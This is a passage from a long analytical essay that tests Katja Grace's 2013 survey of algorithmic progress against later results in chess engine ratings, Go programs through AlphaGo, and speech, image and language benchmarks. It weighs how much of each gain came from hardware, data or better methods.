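| Stockfish 11 and 12 | 3535 | 3554 | 19 |
| Booot 6.5 and 7 | 3429 | 3471 | 42 |
| Komodo 14 and Dragon | 3461 | 3542 | 81 |

*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) lists a later Dragon more than 100 points above the best Komodo without a network. New versions usually include other changes, so the network does not account for all of these gains. On this list, the switch to neural networks added at most about two years' worth of gains at the old rate. For Stockfish, the strongest of the three engines, the gain was smaller than the margin of error.

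Counting the whole gain as algorithmic would also overstate algorithmic progress. SSDF tests both versions on the same machine, but its comparison leaves out the computation developers used to train the networks. Hippke also found that neural engines lose more strength than classical ones on slow hardware, so some of the gain was possible only because computers had become faster.

### Has the trend held since 2013?

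CCRL's lists are the best place to check, because its testers adjust their time limits to match one processor, an Intel chip from 2013. The table combines CCRL's ratings with SSDF's ratings for engines on SSDF's newer machine.

| List | Comparison | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL | Stockfish 3 (2013) and 13 (2021) | 379 | 47 |
| SSDF | Stockfish 9 (2018) and 15 (2022) | 100 | 24 |
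| CCRL Blitz | Leaders in July 2021 and May 2026 | 47 | 10 |

The 47 points a year in the first row come from software alone, whereas software probably contributed between 10 and 30 of Grace's fifty. The lull she observed after 2008 had clearly ended. But part of Stockfish's gain was catching up with Houdini, the top engine in 2013, so the best available software improved somewhat more slowly.

SSDF's ratings rose more slowly than CCRL's even when its hardware improved. Deep Rybka 4, a 2010 engine, is rated 3193 on the older machine, and Stockfish 15 is rated 3574 on the newer one. That is a gain of about 32 points a year over twelve years, including any gain from the better hardware.

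For the last row, CCRL (2026) rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in blitz, where each player has two minutes plus one second per move. Stockfish 14 led the same list in July 2021 with 3745, so the gain was 47 points, or about ten a year. The 2026 entry used eight processor cores, and if the 2021 entry used fewer, software contributed even less than that.

Gains this small are hard to distinguish from changes in the lists themselves. Testers recalculate all the ratings as new games come in, so an engine's rating can change even when the engine doesn't. SSDF (2020) rated Stockfish 11 at 3558 in July 2020, but its rating was 23 points lower in December 2022. In December 2025, the engine Torch v4 led CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, with a rating of 4090 (*The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)*, 2025). By September 2026, the same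 version was rated 4081, and Reckless 0.9.0 led with 4101 (Banks, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, 2026). The top rating rose 11 points in about eight months, while Torch v4's rating fell 9 points with no change to the engine.

Stockfish 18's rating likewise fell from 4103 in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) to 4093 in September. Ratings from different lists aren't comparable. In the same September update, it was rated 3829 on a list for another chess variant, which the tester had just restarted. Sometimes even the order of engines within a list looks wrong. Barua (2024), in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, complained that one CCRL list put Stockfish 17 below two of its predecessors.

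### What draws do to the scale

Chess is very probably a draw with perfect play, so strong engines draw often, and every draw pulls the score towards 50 percent. Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess program Rebel, tested a January 2026 version of Stockfish in 27,000 games against other engines. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports 8,937 wins, 16,705 draws and 1,358 losses, which is a score of 64 percent, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. Stockfish won 87 percent of the games that had a winner, and applying the Elo formula to those games alone gives a lead of 327 points.

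Some chess programmers prefer to rate engines without counting draws. A contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* argues that this keeps gains from shrinking as engines get more time to think. But the fifty points a year come from ratings that count draws, so neither the 100 nor the 327 can be compared directly with the old trend.

When engines draw enough of their games, newer versions become almost impossible to tell apart by rating. *scct unofficial 5* (2026), a hobbyist's list on which the leading engines draw 73 percent of their games, rates Stockfish 18 only three points above Stockfish 17, with a margin of error of five.

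Regan explains why this could put a ceiling on ratings. Suppose today's best engine can draw a share *d* of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. The opponent then scores at most 1 − *d*/2, so its rating can't be higher by more than

400 × log₁₀((1 − *d*/2) / (*d*/2)).

If the engine can draw half its games against a perfect player, that player would be rated at most 191 points above it. If it can draw 73 percent, the limit is 96 points. If it can draw 90 percent, the limit is 35 points, which is less than one year's gain at the old rate of fifty points a year.

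## Did Go programs keep gaining one stone a year?

Go programs gained about one stone a year until the early 2010s, then improved more slowly. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015 and one of the best players in the world in March 2016. If the old trend had continued from 2013, programs would have reached the level of the top professionals between 2016 and 2021. AlphaGo was up to five years ahead of that trend, but it used far more hardware than earlier Go programs.

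### How Go programs search

The tree search that worked in chess failed in Go, partly because Go has many more legal moves to consider. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number at about 250 per position, against 35 in chess. Go positions are also harder to score. A chess program gets a fair estimate by counting pieces, but in Go all stones are alike, and their value can depend on moves far ahead. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, needs no scoring formula. The program plays many fast, partly random games, called playouts, from the current position to the end and records who wins. It spends most of its playouts on the moves with the best results so far but occasionally tries others. As results accumulate, the averages become more accurate and the search goes deeper along the most promising lines.

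### The record up to 2013

Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan.

Grace's best early evidence comes from the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000. The winning program played against teenagers training to become professionals, for prizes that grew as its handicap shrank. The smallest handicap with which a program could win fell by slightly less than one stone a year. The decline was uneven, with a drop from 17 stones to 13 in one year and no change during another three-year period, partly because handicaps changed two stones at a time.

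For later years she used ranks from KGS, an online server where programs play against people. A version of the program Zen gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. Sensei's Library, a Go wiki, collected ranks for other programs, and these also showed a gain of around one stone a year.

Grace also had rough estimates for the years before programs played on KGS, from Sensei's Library and David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the early data were poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The evidence for a gain of one stone a year over three decades is therefore much stronger for the last few years than for the first two decades.

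### How much came from hardware?

Researchers can measure the effect of computing power in Go by changing the number of playouts per move. Grace cites experiments with three programs in which each doubling of playouts added about 100 Elo points, though the gain was smaller at higher levels. Software also mattered. In one of the experiments, MoGo, a leading program in 2008, needed only 64 playouts to match the weaker FatMan with 1,024, although a playout may not take the same amount of computation in both programs.

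Grace concluded that hardware could account for about half of the progress. She didn't show the calculation, and hardware's share depends on how many Elo points a stone is worth. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 to 24 months, it adds 50 to 67 points a year. At 100 points per stone, that is half to two thirds of the yearly gain. But Silver and colleagues equate one dan on KGS with roughly 230 points, which would reduce hardware's share to 22 to 29 percent.

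Programmers also bought more computation. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates that the computing power used by Go programs has doubled every year since 1990, though that period includes AlphaGo. At that rate, the extra computation would account for 100 of the 230 points, or 43 percent. Grace's "around half" is therefore plausible if it covers all the extra computation that programs used, but it looks too high for faster chips alone.

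### When would the trend have reached the professionals?

Zen reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011, according to the reference article *Computer Go*. Silver and colleagues report that its highest rank by the time of their tests was 6 dan, so its best rank in 2013 was 5 or 6 dan.

Placing a top professional on the same scale is harder, but handicap games give one estimate. Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in 2012, and Crazy Stone, another leading program, beat the 9-dan professional Yoshio Ishida with the same handicap in 2013. If each stone is worth one rank, these professionals would be about 9 or 10 dan on KGS.

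Elo ratings give a higher figure. Silver and colleagues rated Crazy Stone, which was also 6 dan on KGS, at 1929. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* put Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent in March 2016, at around 3500. At 230 points per rank, Lee was about seven ranks above Crazy Stone, at about 13 dan. The table shows when a program gaining one stone a year would have reached each level.

| Assumed rank of a top professional on KGS | Starting from 6 dan in 2013 | Starting from 5 dan in 2013 |
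|---|---|---|
| 9 dan | 2016 | 2017 |
| 10 dan | 2017 | 2018 |
| 13 dan | 2020 | 2021 |

The two estimates conflict. The Elo method would put even Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional rated 2908, slightly above 10 dan. The handicap games probably make top professionals look too weak. Each was a single game, and Takemiya and Ishida had won their biggest titles decades earlier. The Elo figures are uncertain because AlphaGo won nearly every even game against the older programs, and such lopsided results give little information about exactly how far apart the programs were. The ranks are also uneven, because the top ones seem to lie closer together than the lower ones (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020).

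### How AlphaGo played

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two deep neural networks. The policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games on the KGS Go server. It guessed the next move correctly 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. DeepMind then made a stronger copy by having it play against itself. The value network learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, to predict who would win.

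During the search, AlphaGo repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

average result so far + bonus,

where the bonus is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*). *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. The program therefore begins with moves that a strong player would consider and turns to others as the bonus shrinks. It scores each new position by giving equal weight to the value network and a playout.

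A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playouts guided by the stronger policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation. Much of the computation had moved from playing to training, which the programs' ratings don't take into account. Silver and colleagues trained the networks on 50 graphics processors for about four weeks in total, or about four processor-years, not counting the self-play games for the value network.

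AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. No program had previously beaten a professional at full-sized Go without receiving extra stones. Lee Sedol, at 9 dan, ranked far above Fan, and *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* recounts that some observers doubted the two players were comparable. Five months after beating Fan, AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1.

### Better method or more hardware?

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on different hardware and with its networks switched off. The table compares some of these versions with the two strongest commercial programs.

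| Program | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 | None | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | None | 1929 |
| AlphaGo without neural networks | 48 | None in use | 1457 |
| AlphaGo, one graphics processor | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |

The distributed version of AlphaGo was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, while the version with one graphics processor was only 252 points above it. Crediting hardware with the difference, about four-fifths of the lead, probably overstates its share, because the single-processor version seems to have had too little hardware to run its networks properly. A second graphics processor added 557 points, while going from two to four added 112 and from four to eight added 40. So large a gain from the first doubling looks more like the removal of a bottleneck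 than the ordinary benefit of a faster machine. The comparison with Crazy Stone is also indirect, because the hardware tests played versions of AlphaGo against one another, at two seconds per move instead of five.

Comparing AlphaGo with and without its neural networks leads to the opposite conclusion. On the same single machine, the networks raised its rating by 1,433 points. This exaggerates the advance over earlier programs, because AlphaGo without networks was much weaker than Crazy Stone and didn't use the machine's graphics processors.

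A rough compromise is to imagine Crazy Stone running on as many ordinary processors as the distributed AlphaGo. Going from 32 processors to 1,202 is 5.2 doublings, worth about 520 points at Grace's rate. The true gain would probably be smaller, because doublings add less at higher levels and programs spread over many machines use extra computation less efficiently. Even with the full 520 points, Crazy Stone would be about 690 points, or three ranks, behind AlphaGo. That gap reflects both AlphaGo's networks and its graphics processors. Their contributions can't be separated by this comparison, because graphics processors would not have helped Crazy Stone.

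Extra hardware improved AlphaGo less once it had enough to run its networks. The distributed version had 25 times as many ordinary processors and 22 times as many graphics processors as the single-machine version, but was rated only 250 points higher, or about 55 points per doubling of hardware.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the victory over Fan a "large, sudden jump in strength". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, which published Grace's survey, argued that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance" (quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*). In his view, a smooth series of technical precursors doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in performance.

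Miles Brundage, writing the day before the match with Lee, thought people should be somewhat less surprised. He argued that one should first adjust for three things:

- **Hardware.** The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary and 280 graphics processors. Brundage found no rival using more than about 36 ordinary processors, though Facebook's darkforest used up to 64 graphics processors.
- **Data.** AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, and nobody yet knew how well it would play without them.
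- **Effort.** Fifteen to twenty people had worked on it, many more than on any earlier Go program he knew of.

He also pointed out that other programs had begun to use neural networks. Darkforest gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. By extending the hardware trend, he estimated that the existing AlphaGo might reach Lee's level if it spent five minutes per move instead of two seconds. That is about seven more doublings, each of which would have to add roughly 50 points. The estimate was reasonable but a little optimistic, because the last hardware increase DeepMind tested had added only about 40 points per doubling. DeepMind was also improving the program before the match, so Lee's defeat didn't test the estimate.

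Yudkowsky and Brundage disagree less than they appear to. Both thought AlphaGo relied heavily on existing technology, and a graph of the best program's strength over time can jump when someone suddenly spends much more on computation, even if strength rises smoothly with the amount of computation used.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a sudden improvement by how many years it would have taken at the past rate of progress. The distributed AlphaGo was 5.3 ranks above Crazy Stone, or about five years of progress at one stone a year. But Zen's best rank rose only from 5 dan in 2011 to 6 dan in 2015, and at that pace the same lead would represent about twenty years. Grace's trend, continued from 2013, would have reached 7 to 9 dan by late 2015, which puts AlphaGo only two to four years ahead. AI Impacts leaves the choice of extrapolation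 to judgement, and the estimate for AlphaGo depends mostly on that choice.

Later results suggest that AlphaGo was a break from the trend of one stone a year. In June 2016, three months after Lee's defeat, Crazy Stone lost an even game to a 3-dan professional, and Zen needed a two-stone handicap to beat a 6-dan professional, according to computer-go.info's *Past computer-computer results*. If Zen was two stones below professional level, it would have reached that level in about 2018 by gaining one stone a year.

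AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, also answered Brundage's questions about hardware and data by showing that the method could improve a lot without human games or more computing power. It had learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee, and it used less computing power, as the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) reports.

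### What a forecaster could have known in 2013

The trend predicted the date of superhuman play well. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended it and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Crazy Stone's programmer, Rémi Coulom, expected it to take about another decade, although other experts were more optimistic. Yamashita was partly lucky, because progress slowed after his forecast and AlphaGo then brought it back to the trend. Refitting the trend in early 2015 would have given a later date.

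Nothing in the ratings indicated that the last few stones would come all at once. If anything, new methods seemed to take hold gradually. Monte Carlo tree search appeared in 2006, but programs using it didn't hold low dan ranks on the full board until 2009, and Grace found similar rates of progress in the 1990s and after 2007. Most of the programs in her data, though, were the work of one or two people or a university group, so she could measure how fast such teams improved but not what a large company could do with a much bigger team and over a thousand processors.

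The ratings also couldn't show that a method useful for Go was maturing in another field. AlphaGo's networks treat the board as a 19-by-19 image and are similar in design to the ones that had transformed image recognition. Grace's chapter on machine learning reported the 2012 ImageNet result but didn't connect it with Go.

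## Did speech, language and vision keep slowing down?

Progress in all three fields mostly sped up. On a standard test using recorded telephone calls, the best speech recognition systems went from getting about one word in seven wrong to one in 23 within a decade. Image recognition and translation also improved sharply. Grace had concluded in 2013 that machine learning showed "steeply diminishing progress". This was the weakest part of her survey, because it relied on accuracy scores that weren't adjusted for hardware and on the impressions of a few researchers.

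### The evidence for a plateau

Much of the case came from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist in New York. In 2012 he wrote that on most tasks in vision and language, even narrow ones, the best software levelled off well below human ability, and that further gains were then extremely slow. In an email that Grace reprints, he describes how a task typically gets to that point:

1. An almost trivial method does fairly well. To work out what a pronoun refers to, a program can pick the most recent noun that fits, and it will be right 75 to 80 percent of the time.
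2. A moderate amount of work brings a clear improvement.
3. Enormous amounts of data, statistics and tuning raise the score a little more.
4. After that, researchers can only do more of the same, for smaller and smaller returns.

One of Davis's examples was machine translation, which researchers score with BLEU, a measure of how much a program's translation overlaps with a human one in words and short phrases. A researcher his department interviewed had scored about 37 out of 100, compared with 35 for the competition. Davis wasn't impressed, but his colleague Ralph Grishman told him that two points were really hard to get. Another example was extracting facts from news stories. A graduate student's program from 1979 got about 40 percent of them right, and 35 years later the best systems were in the mid-60s, though Davis stressed that the two figures weren't comparable.

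Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, thought the word error rate for transcribing conversation was approaching a floor of 20 to 50 percent. This rate counts the words that a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. In parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, reported accuracy rose from 60–77 percent in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992, but only reached 93.2 percent by 2008. In the PASCAL contest, where programs had to find objects such as cats and bicycles in photographs, progress was slow in 2011 and some scores fell.

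Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. The rise in parsing scores from 90 to 93.2 percent took 16 years, but it removed about a third of the errors, which is a bigger improvement than it looks. According to the textbook that supplied the later parsing figures, they aren't directly comparable. For PASCAL, Grace remarks on slow progress in only one year, which is too short a period to establish a plateau. Face recognition didn't fit the pattern, since error rates had fallen a long way across three government evaluations. More money may have helped, as the US Department of Defense doubled its yearly spending on biometrics from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011.

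### The result that didn't fit

The survey also contains the first sign that the plateau was ending. In the ImageNet contest, programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, and an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the program's five guesses. Yann LeCun wrote in his email that Geoffrey Hinton's team won the 2012 contest with 15 percent errors "when everyone else gets 25%". This cut errors by 40 percent in one year, a larger reduction than parsing programs had achieved in 16 years.

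LeCun thought a "ridiculously efficient implementation" on graphics processors had made the difference, rather than a new algorithm. Hinton's team had used a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, and LeCun had worked on such networks for decades. The implementation let the team train a network in about a week on a single machine, and they spent eight months trying out tricks to improve it. By this account, the jump came from old ideas, new chips, a large collection of labelled photographs and the programming needed to bring them together, so it's not clear how much of it counts as algorithmic progress.

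In the email that describes the plateau, Davis also calls Hinton's success a startling improvement, although he places it at PASCAL rather than ImageNet. Grace notes in her summary that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up, but her conclusion mentions only the diminishing returns. Leaving out the speedup was defensible in 2013, when the evidence for a break in the trend was one contest and some emails. By 2017, AI Impacts had added a note to her findings saying that machine learning in particular had since made more progress.

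### What happened to each trend

The table covers six of the survey's tasks and compares results on the same test where possible. The PASCAL score for photographs is average precision, which is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

| Task and measure | Before the change | Afterwards | Old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversation, word errors | 19.3% (2000) | 8.0% (2015), 4.3% (2021) | Broken |
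| PASCAL object detection, average precision | 34% (about 2012) | 58.5% (2014), 86% (2015) | Broken |
| ImageNet, errors | 26% (2011) | 15% (2012), 3.6% (2015), 2.3% (2017) | Broken |
| English to German translation, BLEU | 20.7 (2014) | 28.4 (2017), 35.0 (2018) | Broken |
| Parsing of newspaper text, accuracy | 92% (2006) | 95% (2018), 96% (2020) | Bent |
| Finding a face in a large database, failed searches | 5% (2010), 4% (2014) | 0.2% (2018) | Sped up |

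None of these comparisons holds computation constant, and the later systems used far more of it. The comparisons therefore show that accuracy stopped levelling off, but not how much of the improvement came from algorithms.

Progress on PASCAL followed directly from progress on ImageNet. Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley took a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, trained it further on the much smaller PASCAL collection, and ran it on about 2,000 candidate regions in each picture. They noted that PASCAL scores had levelled off over the previous few years, so the slow progress of 2011 was part of a longer plateau. Their system raised the best score on the 2012 test by more than 30 percent in relative terms. The 86 percent score in 2015 also depended on extra training pictures from another collection.

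On ImageNet, whether progress appears to slow depends on the measure plotted. Accuracy rises steeply in 2012 and then flattens as it approaches 100 percent, which again looks like diminishing returns. The logarithm of the error rate, however, falls in a roughly straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a sudden drop in 2012. Grace had warned about this problem with percentages. The contest ended in 2017, when there was little improvement left to measure.

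Translation systems gained 14 BLEU points in four years, where Grishman had thought gaining two was hard. The comparison somewhat overstates the last system's progress, because its developers trained it on a lot of additional German text. But BLEU also didn't capture all of the improvement. When Google replaced its phrase-based system with a neural one in 2016, the gain in BLEU was modest, but human raters judged that the new system had closed more than half of the gap between the old one and human translators. By 2024, general-purpose language models were winning most of the categories in the main annual translation contest, though its organisers still didn't consider translation solved.

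Parsing came closest to continuing its old trend. Neural parsers were at first about as accurate as the best earlier ones. The clearest gain came in 2018, when Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein at Berkeley gave their parser word representations learned from a large body of unlabelled text. Its accuracy rose from 93.6 to 95.1 percent, which removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. From 2006 to 2020 errors roughly halved, falling somewhat faster each year than before. Fewer researchers now compete on the parsing test, since a language model can answer questions about a sentence without a separate parser.

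Face recognition had not been slowing down over the long run, although database searches improved only slightly between 2010 and 2014, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial systems for the US government. NIST found that search failures then fell twentyfold by 2018, and attributed the drop to convolutional networks.

### Telephone conversations

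Speech has the longest record, most of which concerns two collections of American telephone calls. Switchboard contains calls between strangers discussing an assigned topic, and CallHome contains calls between friends and family. CallHome is harder because the callers interrupt each other more, speak less formally and change the subject more often (*Beyond Fresh Starts*, 2026).

According to *Learning string edit distance*, speech recognisers in the summer of 1996 got more than 45 percent of the words wrong on conversations from Switchboard, while the same technology made under 5 percent errors on text read aloud. The table shows later results. The 1997 figures are the range across six research groups, as listed by ISIP, a speech research group. The others come from single systems, mostly built at IBM.

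| Year | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 35–43% | 54–58% |
| 2000 | 19.3% | – |
| 2004 | 15.2% | – |
| 2014 | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

All the Switchboard results since 2000 use the same recordings, except the 2004 result, which comes from a different evaluation. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) traces most of this history and adds an earlier figure of 43 percent for 1995.

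Moore's impression of a slowdown was right for the years before he wrote. Errors fell by about 15 percent a year between 1995 and 2000, but by only about 6 percent a year over the next four years. His floor for error rates was too high even then, at least for Switchboard, where the best systems had been below 20 percent for more than a decade. The floor fit CallHome better. IBM's 2015 comparison includes CallHome results for five other systems, four with error rates between 19 and 24 percent and one at 26 percent.

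At first, deep networks made good results easier to get, but not much better. Saon and colleagues remark that several groups could now reach error rates of 12 to 14 percent with much simpler systems than the elaborate one that scored 15.2 percent in 2004. The large gains came between 2015 and 2017, when errors on Switchboard fell by almost a fifth each year. The pace then dropped back to about 6 percent a year, as the systems approached the point where people disagree about what was said.

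### Better methods or more recordings?

The record doesn't separate algorithms from hardware, but it does let us compare systems trained on the same amount of speech. IBM's 2014 system, trained on about 300 hours of Switchboard calls, had an error rate of 10.4 percent. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reports 5.0 percent with the same 300 hours. On CallHome, the rate fell from 19.1 to 10.0 percent. Errors roughly halved in seven years without any more training speech. The 2021 system also beat IBM's 2015 system, which was trained on 1,975 hours.

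This reflects more than better algorithms. The 2021 system combined three networks, ran on newer graphics processors, and used a component for predicting likely word sequences that was trained on transcripts of a larger collection of calls. But the gains can't be explained just by developers training their systems on more recordings.

In 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated the historical trend and expected machines to reach human accuracy on Switchboard, which they took to be an error rate of about 4 percent, within a decade. They thought this would probably require several orders of magnitude more training data and more sophisticated networks. The date held up well, but the extra data turned out to be unnecessary for this test. IBM reached 4.3 percent six years later using about 2,000 hours of speech, roughly the amount it had used in 2015.

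Whether machines had matched people earlier depends on which people they are compared with. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared Microsoft's system with professional transcribers working on the same calls. The transcribers had error rates of 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome, and the system did about as well. A few months later, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported an error rate of 5.5 percent for IBM's newer system, which was still worse than the human performance measured in the paper. Later work puts the human error rate anywhere from 5.1 to 5.9 percent.

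By 2021 machine error rates were below that whole range, and Tüske and colleagues described their result as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) repeats three caveats about the 4.3 percent error rate. Most of the speakers in the test also appear in the training recordings, the developers had tuned their settings on the test itself, and the estimate of the human error rate may be too high. On other sets of calls, the same IBM system had error rates between 4.6 and 9.0 percent.

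### Outside the standard tests

A system that does well on one collection of recordings can do much worse on another. OpenAI tested Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on collections that Whisper had not been trained on. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports error rates of 13.8 percent on Switchboard and 17.6 percent on CallHome, several times those of IBM's specialised system the year before. The scoring rules differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

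The same paper describes a forecast of a plateau that proved wrong but had some merit. In 2015 a system called Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.3 percent on clearly read audiobooks, slightly below the 5.8 percent its developers measured for people. They suspected that a general system had little room left to improve on such speech. By 2021 the best result was 1.4 percent. But recognisers trained on those audiobooks made about twice as many errors as a person on other recordings, so much of the apparent superhuman accuracy came from familiarity with the test.

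Whisper narrowed that gap. The table compares it with wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on the audiobooks that made as few errors on them as Whisper did.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear speech | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

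The first row alone shows no progress between these two systems. Whisper came within a fraction of a percentage point of professional human transcribers on 25 varied recordings.

Moore's floor has lasted longest in meetings. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that the best systems still had error rates above about 20 percent on a 2005 collection of office meetings. Those rates also count words credited to the wrong speaker, which makes the task harder than plain transcription. Overlapping voices and distant microphones remain a problem despite progress on telephone calls.

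Testing has moved in the same direction. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare 86 recognisers on 12 datasets, which include long recordings and several languages. According to *Position* (2026), they built the leaderboard partly because short English recordings dominated the testing of recognisers. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), whose results are hosted by the voice company Hume AI, focuses on accents, emotional speech, background noise and natural conversation, all of which still make recognisers less accurate. Switchboard and CallHome remain in common use, but low error rates on them are no longer a good measure of the state of the art.

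### How many hours until zero errors?

Grace's chapter contains one numerical extrapolation that later systems can test. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, asked how much training speech a recogniser would need to match a person. He took published results for broadcast news from systems trained on anything from a few minutes to 140 hours, and noticed that errors fell in a nearly straight line when he plotted them against the logarithm of the hours:

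error rate = *a* − *b* × log₁₀(hours).

In one series, the error rate fell from 26.4 percent with 8 hours of speech to 21.0 percent with 140, or about 4.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in speech. At that rate, reaching zero errors would take about 9.5 million hours in all, a little under five more tenfold increases. Moore estimated 3 to 10 million hours from these results and 600,000 to 800,000 from a second set.

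The weak part was the straight line, which has to cross zero eventually and would then predict a negative error rate. The data also don't follow a straight line. In the second set, a system trained on human transcripts had an error rate of 33.3 percent with 1 hour of training data, 20.7 percent with 33 hours and 18.0 percent with 123. A line through the last two points reaches zero at about 790,000 hours, close to Moore's upper figure, while a line through the first and last points reaches it at about 35,000. The estimate therefore changes twentyfold depending on which point the line starts from.

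A power law, in which the error rate falls by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in hours, fits this kind of data more naturally because the predicted error rate never reaches zero. If the curve is drawn through the results for 33 and 123 hours, the error rate falls by about 22 percent per tenfold increase. At 680,000 hours, the predicted error rate is about 7 percent.

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, which is in the lower part of Moore's range. About 438,000 of those hours were English speech with English transcripts, and the rest were other languages and translations. An exact match with his forecast would be unlikely, because Moore's data came from news broadcasts with carefully prepared transcripts, while Whisper's came from the internet and often had sloppy ones. Still, Whisper's error rate was well above zero on every test. It was about 4 percent on talks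 and read newspaper text, which are probably the closest to broadcast news.

Whisper's developers also trained a medium-sized version on fractions of the data, which tests the straight line more directly. The error rates are averages over 12 English datasets.

| Hours of training speech | English word errors |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
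| 681,070 | 9.9% |

At 54,486 hours the error rate was 10.9 percent, though a line through the first and third rows would have reached zero at about 47,000 hours. The next 12-fold increase in data lowered the rate by only one more point. Whisper's developers suggest that the model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to use all that speech, or that English recognition may be nearing the limit set by unclear recordings and faulty transcripts. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. More speech helps a good deal in other languages, where error rates are still high. Comparing languages, the developers found that errors halve with every 16-fold increase in the hours available.

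Moore wanted to show that needing ten million hours of speech was unreasonable, not to recommend collecting it. He estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech, and that a recogniser trained on that much would still get 10 to 20 percent of the words wrong. (The medium-sized Whisper model had a 14.4 percent error rate when trained on 13,621 hours, though on different recordings.) He concluded that machines needed two to three orders of magnitude more speech than people and that researchers should look for methods that learn more from the same data.

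That conclusion has held up better than the extrapolation. IBM's results with 300 hours show that such methods existed. But the gap with people in how much speech they learn from hasn't closed. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes a study of listening in noise in which the version of Whisper that outperformed human listeners had learned from more than 500 years of continuous speech. That is about 4.4 million hours, or some 400 times what Moore's ten-year-old has heard.

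### Language caught up later

At the end of 2016 it was still possible to argue that Davis had been right about language. Deep learning had produced obvious jumps in image and speech recognition, but most language tasks showed nothing similar:

- Programs had steadily improved at the analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, and did about as well as the average applicant, without deep learning.
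- Scores for picking the sentence that answers a question had also risen steadily. Neural networks joined in 2014 but were no great advance on the best methods of 2013.
- In recognising whether two passages mean the same thing, the best result came from an older statistical technique.
- In translation, BLEU scores from different years and language pairs gave no clear sign of a jump, whatever human raters thought.

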